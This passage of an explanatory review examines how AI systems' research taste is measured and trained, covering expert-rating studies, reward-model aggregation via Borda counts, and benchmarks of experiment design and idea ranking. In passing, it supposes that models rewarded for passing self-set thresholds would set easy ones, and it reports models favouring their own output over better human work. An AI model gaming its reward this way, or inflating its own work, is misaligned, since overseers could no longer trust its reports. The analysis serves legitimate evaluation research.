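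Models trained on one criterion were mostly poor at the others. In biology, the model trained only on novelty scored 64% on novelty, 45% on feasibility and 49% on probability. Across the four fields, its accuracy on feasibility was between 41% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing, presumably because scientists often found the more novel hypotheses harder to test. The one exception was a model trained only on probability, which scored 62% on novelty in biology, even though training on novelty didn't help with probability. The model trained on all three criteria did about as well on each as the model trained only on that criterion, so keeping three scores reduced accuracy little, if at all.

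### What happens when experts talk

Each scientist in that study rated hypotheses about their own paper, so the ratings can't show how much two scientists would disagree about the same idea. Baig and colleagues collected ratings that can show this when they built *TASTE*. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each set of three from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. The team could therefore compare each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been part of the same discussion.

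Before the discussions, researchers agreed with these outsiders 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, and counting only judgements made with strong confidence, agreement was 68%. Neither step achieved this alone:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Averaging a confident researcher's first scores with their partner's gave 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something that averaging did not. Each figure for strong confidence comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

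The recordings help explain why talking might work better than averaging. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. A partner can correct a misreading in a sentence, whereas averaging leaves half of the error in the score. In another 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text caused 6%, and uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question caused 5%. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. An experiment might settle those. But careful reading and experiments may not resolve the 21% that came from researchers weighting the same criteria differently, as Kuhn would have expected.

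To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Often no outsider had scored both proposals in a pair, so they estimated agreement by combining scores from different people, which gave 77%. On the 50 pairs where they could compare scores directly, agreement was 83%.

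Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers, and one of them supplied 38, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it predicts those three people's taste.

Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the best of the 19 models in the study. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is only just distinguishable from guessing. People scored 77%, but they had talked the proposals over, while the model worked alone, and the pairs were chosen because someone had a strong preference. The gap therefore doesn't show that a single researcher reading a proposal for the first time would beat the model.

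### One score for two camps

Filtering for agreement makes a cleaner test, but it removes the cases in which experts really do want different things. A reward model trained on everyone's judgements has to combine them somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the usual method does. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but that the model can't see, such as who made it. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such judgements ranks items by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An item's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another item in the set:

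BC(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the other items b

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each item any score, so a real reward model will follow the rule only approximately.

Suppose 60% of a field's scientists are cautious and 40% are adventurous, and we can measure on a common scale how much each group values three ideas. Idea A is a safe extension of known work, B is a weaker version of A, and C is a long shot.

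| | Value to the cautious 60% | Value to the adventurous 40% | Average value | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Idea B | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Idea C | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Everyone prefers A to B, and 60% prefer A to C, so A's Borda count is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.80. A policy trained on the fitted scores would therefore learn to propose ideas like A. But C has the highest average value, because the adventurous scientists gain eight points if the lab picks C over A, while the cautious ones lose only two. The comparisons don't record the sizes of these gains and losses. The fitted scores also give C a 58% chance of beating B, although 60% of the scientists prefer B.

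Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical values by least squares, instead of to preferences, would recover the average. This is a reason to collect ratings as well as preferences. But the average is only meaningful if a point on the rating scale means the same to both groups of scientists, which is the problem of comparability that Okasha raised about criteria. The reward model of Bao and colleagues avoids this assumption by comparing ratings only within each scientist, but it loses any information about who cares more.

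A Borda count also depends on which other ideas are in the set. Suppose someone adds three slightly weaker variants of C, the long shot. The adventurous camp prefers each variant to A and B, the cautious camp prefers A and B to each variant, and everyone prefers C to its variants. C's Borda count rises to 0.76 and A's falls to 0.68, so C ranks first without any scientist changing their mind. This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it could easily matter in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same idea.

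People who understand the rule can exploit it. With two variants of C in the set instead of three, A and C tie at 0.70. If the adventurous scientists then falsely claim to prefer B to A, A drops to 0.60 and C wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues use voting theory to show that such incentives to misreport are a general problem when one model combines many people's preferences.

### Learning a distribution, or a model for each person

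Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, estimates the probability of each score an item could receive. For idea C, the ideal output would be a 60% chance of a score of 4 and a 40% chance of a score of 10. They tried the method on data for training chatbots, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The method detected that these two objectives conflicted, although the data did not identify them. The team could then favour answers that scored well even at the low end of their range, which made the model much less likely to prefer answers to harmful requests. A research funder might sometimes want to do the opposite and look for ideas that a minority considers superb.

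A wide distribution can show that an idea divides opinion, but not why. Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish two groups that firmly disagree from scientists who keep changing their minds. To tell these apart, a developer has to record who made each judgement, and can then train a model for each group or person.

In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers and three LLMs each rated the same 2,000 ideas. Five language models had written the ideas in response to 400 real research requests. The team trained a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model on each rater's ratings, then tested every reward model on every rater's preferences.

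| Preferences to predict | Model trained on the same person | Model trained on the other PhD researcher | Models trained on LLM ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 77% | 75% | 54–67% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80% | 75% | 46–62% |

Having a personal model added only two points for one researcher and five for the other. The gap between people and LLMs was much larger. A model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted Gemini 3.7 Flash's preferences 91% of the time but the second researcher's only 46%. Part of this gap may be because the LLMs gave seven separate scores while the people gave one overall rating. Even so, the gap is a strong reason not to replace a panel of scientists with LLM judges, which may agree with each other because they share preferences.

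Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small idea generator. Another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording would not raise the score. The first researcher preferred the personal generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce results at least this high 10% and 29% of the time, respectively. The three LLM raters also preferred the generator trained on their own ratings to those trained on each other's. Neither PhD researcher made that comparison, so it is unknown whether they would notice the difference between their own generator and their colleague's.

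Few scientists will rate 2,000 ideas, so the 15 comparisons per person used by Fan and colleagues are more realistic. Their method scores every proposal on six shared criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and starts with the same weights for everyone. It then adjusts the weights for each researcher and adds personal rules that apply only to some kinds of proposal. For their seven quantum researchers, the shared weights alone scored 0.680 on a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to confident choices. The score was 0.679 with personal weights and 0.693 once personal rules were added. That gain is equivalent to about one of the 70 test comparisons.

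The shared model did better than three existing methods for learning personal preferences, which scored between 0.595 and 0.642. GPT-5.5 scored 0.479 when given a researcher's 15 comparisons in its prompt. Baig and colleagues found that samples of the researchers' earlier judgements could mislead models, which often resorted to checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Fan and colleagues also tested their full system with 20 researchers who were exploring proposals. The researchers engaged more with the system's choice in 68% of the cases where it ranked proposals differently from an LLM with the same interaction history. This is encouraging for the system as a whole, but the comparison doesn't show how much personal taste contributed, because the shared model without any personal adjustment might have done just as well.

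The evidence so far suggests that a good shared model captures most of what can be predicted about an individual, and that small amounts of personal data add little. Personal models are still the obvious remedy when two people reliably want different things. The case for separate models by field is somewhat better, at least in biology.

### What a model inherits from its experts

A more basic objection to learning from experts is that they like ideas that resemble their own. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists rated such hypotheses as more likely to be true, more feasible and less novel. A model trained on these ratings could learn to treat familiarity as a sign of truth.

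This preference for hypotheses like their own may be less of a bias than it seems. The scientists were judging hypotheses about puzzles they had already studied, and many of them knew how their own hypotheses had turned out. If the data had supported a hypothesis, a similar one would naturally seem probable, testable and no longer new. Scientists also have the equipment and skills for work close to their own. But they remained more willing to pursue similar hypotheses even after the regression accounted for their ratings of probability, testability and novelty. And although it is sensible for one scientist to prefer familiar work, it may not be for a whole field.

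The reward model learned from the three ratings other than willingness to pursue, so some of the scientists' habits can't directly affect it. For example, a senior scientist's general reluctance to pursue AI ideas has no effect on which of two hypotheses that scientist considers more novel. The preference for familiar ideas can still affect the model, because similarity affects all three ratings and the model's prompt includes the scientist's own hypotheses. Rewarding a generator for probability would encourage it to restate those hypotheses, while rewarding it for novelty would encourage it to avoid them. If a developer copied the weights scientists use when deciding what to pursue, the generator would also inherit their caution.

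How cautious experts appear depends on who they are and what they are asked. The researchers who compared proposals for *TASTE* were advising on projects for other people, and were instructed to reward ideas that would make advanced AI go well. Baig and colleagues had five models judge which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more tractable. The researchers' preferences correlated positively with novelty (between 0.36 and 0.51) and negatively with tractability. They tended to prefer the newer and harder project, while the scientists in the larger survey leaned towards the safer one. Asking experts what they would fund might therefore teach a model a bolder taste than asking what they would do themselves.

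Combining many scientists' preferences would not necessarily remove their bias toward familiar ideas. If everyone prefers ideas close to their own work, ideas near the centre of the field get high average scores because they are fairly close to many people's work. Personal models, on the other hand, can keep offering scientists variations on what they already do. They might keep the field more diverse, but each scientist would see few unfamiliar ideas. Bao and colleagues also warn that their models learned current taste and will need recalibration as fields change.

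A model can't learn how experts would judge ideas they never see. Hypotheses predicting that an expected effect is absent appeared in 0.8% of the human-written papers, and every language model proposed them even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a human-written paper proposed one, none of the models did. Such hypotheses can be important, as when Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether and failed to find it. But the scientists rated only what the models had proposed, so the reward model had almost no examples to learn from about when a prediction of no effect is worth testing.

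## How good is the research judgement of current AI systems?

Besides comparing finished proposals, taste includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and in 2026 several groups tested how well models do these things. The best models now design experiments more efficiently than human experts, at least when they get a score as feedback. The evidence that they can choose good problems, or the best of their own ideas, is much weaker.

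### Designing experiments for a fixed goal

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the eight tasks in *TasteVal* from scratch, so that no model could have found a solution online. They keep these tasks secret but published another that they had left out of the set. In it, participants get about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select the 500 million that will best train a small language model. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and every language counts equally in the score. Participants therefore have to decide how strictly to filter the Chinese text and how often to repeat the Zulu.

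Participants describe each experiment to the separate coding agent, which is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether it is working for a person. Another model checks that the description leaves no research decisions to the agent. The agent runs the experiment on one H100 graphics processor and reports the score on a validation set, but scores on a hidden test set decide the final result. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of processor time. Separating research decisions from coding doesn't seem to hurt models' performance, because Opus 4.8 did about as well when it did both.

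The human baseline comes from 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

To compare a model with the expert, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of whichever attempt was weaker and calculate

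compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach that score / model's hours to reach that score

The weaker attempt always counts as having used all 40 hours. Suppose the expert finishes with an accuracy of 80%, and the model passes 80% after 16 hours. The multiplier is 40 / 16 = 2.5. If, on another task, the model finishes at 70% and the expert passed 70% after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. The average across tasks is a geometric mean, so these two results combine to √(2.5 × 0.25) = 0.79, slightly below the expert. For models far from the expert's level, the calculation uses weaker reference models as intermediate steps.

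Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's results on them can differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The best multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

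The quality of the final solutions has improved more slowly. On a scale where a weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final solution scores 1, the models' scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can improve at different rates because progress usually slows late in an attempt. Even for Claude Fable 5.1, only 43% of attempts still improved after 30 hours. A model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may therefore have matched the expert many hours earlier. Most of the rapid recent progress has been in how quickly models reach good solutions.

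### When nobody supplies the score

One objection to *TasteVal* is that it measures how well a model can raise a given score, which is a small part of taste. Its tasks come with a fast, reliable score, and scientists rarely have one. Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that most research requires choosing a direction before any reliable short-term objective exists. Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this, writing that their tasks are deliberately easy to verify and don't measure the choice of problem, and that progress so far has come from "shallow and moderate optimization".

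They also tested part of the objection by hiding the score. In new versions of four tasks, the model knew that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and had no validation data. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The hidden-score figures also understate the models' performance, because the experts they were compared with could see the score. Both multipliers fell by slightly more than half, so the test gives no reason to think that models are improving more slowly at tasks where the score is hidden.

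Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data was. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its scores on that data were often poor predictors of the real scores. A model without a metric therefore creates a proxy for one, and the quality of that proxy limits how good its later choices can be.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a language model search the literature and sort 540 submissions from 18 models into four classes:

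- Tuned: an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- Composed: a new combination of published components, each used essentially as published.
- Modified: at least one component has a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one component doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the models' submissions counted as Invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so none of those counted as Invented either. People and models could evidently do well on these tasks by combining known methods, so the tasks can't show whether either would invent something if a problem required it. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend may slow if further progress requires new ideas.

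### Interpreting results

Models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

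A researcher who hasn't measured the variation may mistake a lucky run for progress and base the next ten experiments on it. The models' high multipliers suggest that this mistake did limited damage in *TasteVal*, where Jaffe and Sherburn chose scoring functions with little noise. It would probably do more damage in fields with noisier measurements.

Predicting results is a related skill, because a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out can skip it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. They measured the error as

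|predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores

The error is measured relative to how much the score had been changing from one experiment to the next, so a prediction that is off by 0.04 when the score had been changing by 0.10 has an error of 0.4. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation between runs keeps the error from falling below 0.21. The best models are now about halfway between the two. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, so this skill hasn't suddenly accelerated as the compute multiplier did.

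More thinking may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens and keep working while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so it may not have improved.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has found similar weaknesses in more ordinary work. It gives models tasks from its own staff, ranging from graphic design to planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in that second test met the standard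 Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The tasks also require skills other than taste, so the kinds of mistake are more informative here than the total scores.

### Choosing a question in political science

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading scholar in a field with no agreed score. Hall and Myers asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, each with an important question and a credible way to answer it. As examples of good taste, the models were given summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, Hall's former adviser. PhD candidates and language models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without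 knowing which was which. The judges chose which design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach them more about something important.

On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although these states usually differ in other ways too. Almost all new models from January 2026 onward beat Snyder more than half the time. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. For example, researchers can compare districts where a candidate barely won with districts where a similar candidate barely lost.

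The models' questions were mostly no better than Snyder's, and often worse. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design comparisons, but no OpenAI model won more than half of its question comparisons. Only Fable 5.1 chose significantly better questions than Snyder.

The comparison of designs may overstate the models' ability, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old and today's models have read later research on natural experiments. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so some of the impressive designs may depend on data that don't exist. The comparison of questions may understate the models' ability, because Snyder's questions come from highly cited papers. A model that loses to them might still choose better questions than an ordinary political scientist.

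The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that a question's value may depend partly on a person having asked it, in which case a model would have no objective target. But if the graders had been guessing, every model would have won about half its comparisons. If a model reliably won less than half, that would suggest either that the graders shared some standard, perhaps one too weak to show up in individual comparisons, or that the AI graders had a preference.

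When Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model, its median forecast for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This calculation assumes that models get better at choosing problems as quickly as they get better at designing experiments. Hall and Myers' results are some evidence against that assumption, at least outside AI research.

### Choosing the next step of a project

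Trehan and Chopra tested models on a smaller choice, what a project should do next. They took 19 recent machine-learning papers and described each project's goal, hypotheses and results. In each of 80 pairs, the models chose between a direction the paper's authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders and was counted as agreeing with the authors only if it chose their direction both times, so guessing would score 25%.

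The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, agreed with the authors on 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, whichever direction was shown first. They preferred the other direction in both orders on 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and their choices on the rest changed with the order. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer to the project description by a simple measure of text similarity. A rule that always picked the more similar text would have scored 80%, better than any of the models.

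Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs, seeing each in only one order. When they made a choice, they chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. To make the models' scores roughly comparable, we can count each choice that changed with the order as half an agreement. The best model then scores about 75%, and the worst between 54% and 59%. The comparison is only approximate because people and models answered different sets of pairs, but it doesn't show that people were clearly better.

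Agreement with authors is a doubtful measure of taste, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct. They are more interested in the disagreements. On 24 of the pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the direction the authors didn't choose. In a common type of disagreement, the models preferred scaling up or generalising a method, while the authors proposed improving or applying it. If many labs used such models to plan their next steps, the labs might all move in the same direction.

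### Anticipating a whole field

*IdeaTaste* compares language models with entire research communities in areas such as code generation and automated research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to the end of 2025. Another model summarised each proposal and each of the communities' 2026 papers under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each paper, a judge model then checked whether any of the five most similar proposals matched it under each heading.

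Rare agreements count for more. The weight of heading i is

wᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of human papers that agree under that heading with at least one of the five most similar human papers. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers shared a problem with another paper in this way, but only 4% shared an approach. The weights are therefore 1.8 for a problem and 4.6 for an approach. A paper's score is the weight of its matched headings divided by the total weight.

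On average, the models reached 18% of the human level. The human level is itself low, since the 2026 papers matched each other at a rate of only 11% to 14%, so the models' match rate was about 2%. The models reached 26% of the human level on a similar measure of which literature they cited. Each set of 300 proposals was much smaller than the set of papers, which makes a match less likely. But when two of the models wrote as many proposals as there were papers, their scores rose only slightly and stayed well below the human level.

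The models usually missed the approach rather than the topic. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals covered most of the tasks and methods that people worked on, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. For example, one 2026 paper concerned models made of many "experts", which have to be moved into fast memory when needed. The researchers retrained the part that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI model working on the same problem proposed leaving the network unchanged and predicting which experts to load next.

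Hall and Myers, by contrast, found models better at designs than at questions. This may be because a political scientist can often take a good design from a known family of methods, whereas *IdeaTaste* checks whether a proposal contains the same specific mechanism as a paper. The studies also used different models. *IdeaTaste* tested no leading frontier model, and its six included small or older ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout.

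### Does matching human papers punish originality?

A proposal that matches no 2026 paper could still be a good idea that the community overlooked. To test this, *IdeaTaste* had eleven experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which. Half the proposals matched a 2026 paper and half matched none. The table shows how far the average proposal scored below the average paper in each half, on a scale from 0 to 100.

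| | Proposals that matched a paper | Proposals that matched none |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Overall rating | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Feasibility | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Expected success | 14.8 | 25.8 |

The team concludes that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. This is reasonable for the average proposal, since reviewers expected unmatched proposals to fail more often than matched ones. Overall, though, reviewers rated both groups about equally far below the papers.

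The reply is less convincing for the few proposals that matter most. Reviewers can be wrong about an unusual idea, since they judge its expected success before anyone has tried it. They also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, compared with 39% of the papers, and this suspicion may have lowered their ratings. The published papers also described ideas that had already worked well enough to write up.

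The results for individual models are a bigger problem for the measure. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, and reviewers gave it the highest rating, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. One possible explanation is that vague proposals are easier to match. Whatever the reason, training a model to raise its matching score might make its proposals worse.

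### Telling new ideas from old ones

An automated researcher also needs to know whether its idea is new. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built NovBench to test how well language models assess the novelty of papers. According to Information Matters' *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?* (2026), the models identified the main contributions fairly well but struggled with fine distinctions. When a paper had several contributions, the models tended to discuss only some. General-purpose models were too positive, and some specialised ones were too critical.

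Authors may be able to raise the scores that AI systems give their work by calling it new. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) searched the abstracts of 99,245 articles submitted to a British assessment of university research for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty. ChatGPT scored abstracts with such a phrase higher for quality in all four broad subject groups. In 30 of 34 fields, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour.

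Work that claims to be new may in fact be more original, so this alone doesn't show that the phrases raised the scores. But ChatGPT also tended to rank these abstracts higher than they ranked by the average score that human assessors gave the authors' departments. That average is a rough proxy for an article's quality, so the comparison suggests that the phrases had some influence but doesn't prove it.

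People can also be too impressed by novelty. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, experts who didn't know where the ideas came from rated those from language models as more novel than human ones. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2026), researchers carried out ideas from that study. Kanke writes that the models' advantage then disappeared, while the *IdeaTaste* team writes only that it narrowed. An idea can look original on paper partly because nobody has yet found out why it doesn't work. The *IdeaTaste* reviewers seem to have allowed for this, since they marked the proposals down far more for expected success than for presentation.

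### Ranking one's own ideas

In *rTaste*, Kanke tested whether models can pick the best of their own ideas. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments while working alone and another five as a team of copies. It set a threshold for each experiment, such as an improvement of 5 percentage points, and gave the probability that the result would pass it. It then ranked each set of five from most to least worth pursuing. One of the 84 runs failed, which left 415 experiments. A separate model attempted all of them, and three models audited the results.

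The proposals were often good. The auditors and two novelty judges found 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of all the experiments that went beyond the paper in this way, whether or not they were sound and valuable. Different models also proposed the same ideas. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a mathematical argument, both alone and in teams.

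The models' rankings added little. The experiment a model ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of runs, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the model had written down first did almost as well. The difference was 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15. The two were the same experiment in 47% of runs.

This order favours safe choices. The experiment written first was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of runs, compared with 35% for the one written fifth. First choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and last choices 29%. But reviewers found that half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

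The models' forecasts were better than their rankings, though not by much. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails, so lower is better. The models averaged 0.192, while a forecaster who used only the pass rate for the other papers would have scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals did about as well. The research that went into the proposals therefore gave their authors no measurable advantage in predicting the results.

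Passing a threshold also depends on where the model sets it. Four runs on one paper tested the same hypothesis, and reviewers agreed that all four results supported it. Three runs had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. A developer who rewarded models for passing their own thresholds would encourage them to set easy ones.

Kanke had no human comparison, so these results don't show that models are worse than people at ranking their own ideas. The models also had the information that all five experiments would run, which gave them less reason to rank the experiments carefully. The auditors' ratings are a weak standard because the auditors saw the results before rating the experiments, and two of the three were models under test. The auditors too ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so they could have missed an unusual experiment that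 was the best choice.

Other evidence suggests that models have trouble judging their own work. In Epoch's tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Kanke proposes giving models a fixed budget to divide among their ideas and letting them change the plan after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget for comparison.

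## How can several criteria be kept apart instead of summed?

A developer can keep novelty, soundness and importance separate in the reward, in a judge's checklist, in written feedback or in the final ranking. But eventually training has to make one idea more probable than another, or a lab has to choose one to fund, and most methods make that comparison with a single number. These methods differ in how late they compute the number and in whether a strength can hide a serious weakness before then.

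### Vector rewards and Pareto fronts

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each answer earns a vector, a list with one number for each criterion. Suppose three ideas have these scores.

| | Novelty | Soundness | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safe extension | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

All three belong to the Pareto front, because each idea that beats another on one criterion loses to it on the other. But no weighted sum ranks the compromise first. If novelty has weight w and soundness has weight 1 − w, the long shot scores w, the safe extension scores 1 − w and the compromise scores 0.45. Because the weights add up to 1, either the long shot or the safe extension always scores at least 0.5. So even if a developer trained a hundred policies with different weights, none would learn to prefer the compromise.

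Maximising the worst score does pick it, by 0.45 to 0. This rule makes sense if each criterion is nearly worthless without the other, as when a novel method can't work or a sound experiment tests something everybody knows. But the worst score is also a single number. The rule ranks (0.45, 0.45) and (0.45, 1) equally, and it requires 0.45 for novelty to mean as much as 0.45 for soundness, which is the comparability problem Okasha raised.

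It also matters whether training averages across ideas before or after taking the worst score. A policy that proposes the long shot half the time and the safe extension the other half averages 0.5 on each criterion, which beats the compromise on both. If training maximises the lower of these two averages, the mixture wins, even though every idea in it scores 0 on one criterion. If training instead takes each idea's worst score and then averages those, the mixture gets 0 and the compromise wins. A funder with hundreds of projects might accept the mixture, but a lab that can fund only one project probably shouldn't.

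A threshold also prevents a high score on one criterion from making up for too low a score on another. If a lab requires a soundness of at least 0.4 and then maximises novelty, it picks the compromise, but at 0.5 only the safe extension qualifies. Small changes in the threshold or small errors in the scores can therefore change the winner.

A lexical order ranks ideas by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. Finely graded scores hardly ever tie, so the later criteria rarely matter. If soundness comes first, a dull idea scoring 0.81 on it beats a brilliant one scoring 0.80. The usual fix is to treat all scores above a threshold as tied. A biologist who accepts no chance of releasing a pathogen can then put safety first and still compare the safe projects on other criteria.

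A lab can also keep the whole Pareto front and let people choose from it. This works well for two criteria but badly for many. Among 1,000 ideas with independent scores, the front contains on average about 7 ideas for two criteria, 29 for three and 76 for four. With ten criteria it contains about 765, so it rules out less than a quarter of the ideas. The front is smaller when criteria tend to rise together, but more novel ideas are often less feasible, which makes it larger.

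In *COGTRL* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 rated research ideas from a small Llama model on five criteria that were not used in training. Ordinary GRPO training raised significance from 28.9 to 67.9 but lowered feasibility from 59.8 to 42.1. The paper's new method scored 46.5 on significance and 57.2 on feasibility, and did best on the other three criteria. The untrained model still had the highest feasibility, so all three versions are on the Pareto front. Separate scores make these trade-offs visible, but choosing a version still requires deciding how much feasibility matters.

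GRPO also needs a single advantage for each answer, so a policy trained on vectors of scores needs a rule for turning each vector into one number at every update. If the rule weights the criteria, developers can train a separate policy for each set of weights, or one policy that takes the weights as an input. Either way, they can choose the weights after training. But if the novelty score overrates grand claims, giving novelty more weight will produce more of them.

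### Rubrics taken from papers

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. People supply the goal, so the method teaches the model to design experiments more than to choose problems.

The team had Llama 4 Maverick extract research goals from machine-learning papers, along with 15 criteria for a good plan and a reference solution for each goal. Claude Sonnet 4 selected the best goal from each paper and its ten best criteria, which gave 6,872 goals for training. The model being trained, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model then graded the plan using the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, such as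 being specific or avoiding needless cost. A criterion counted as met only if this list was empty.

The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty for breaking the length limit. The last step therefore still combines the verdicts into a single number, which loses much of the information about which criteria were met. Ten yes-or-no verdicts can come out in 1,024 ways, but the share has only 11 possible values. A plan that meets five of the ten criteria could have any of 252 combinations of strengths and weaknesses.

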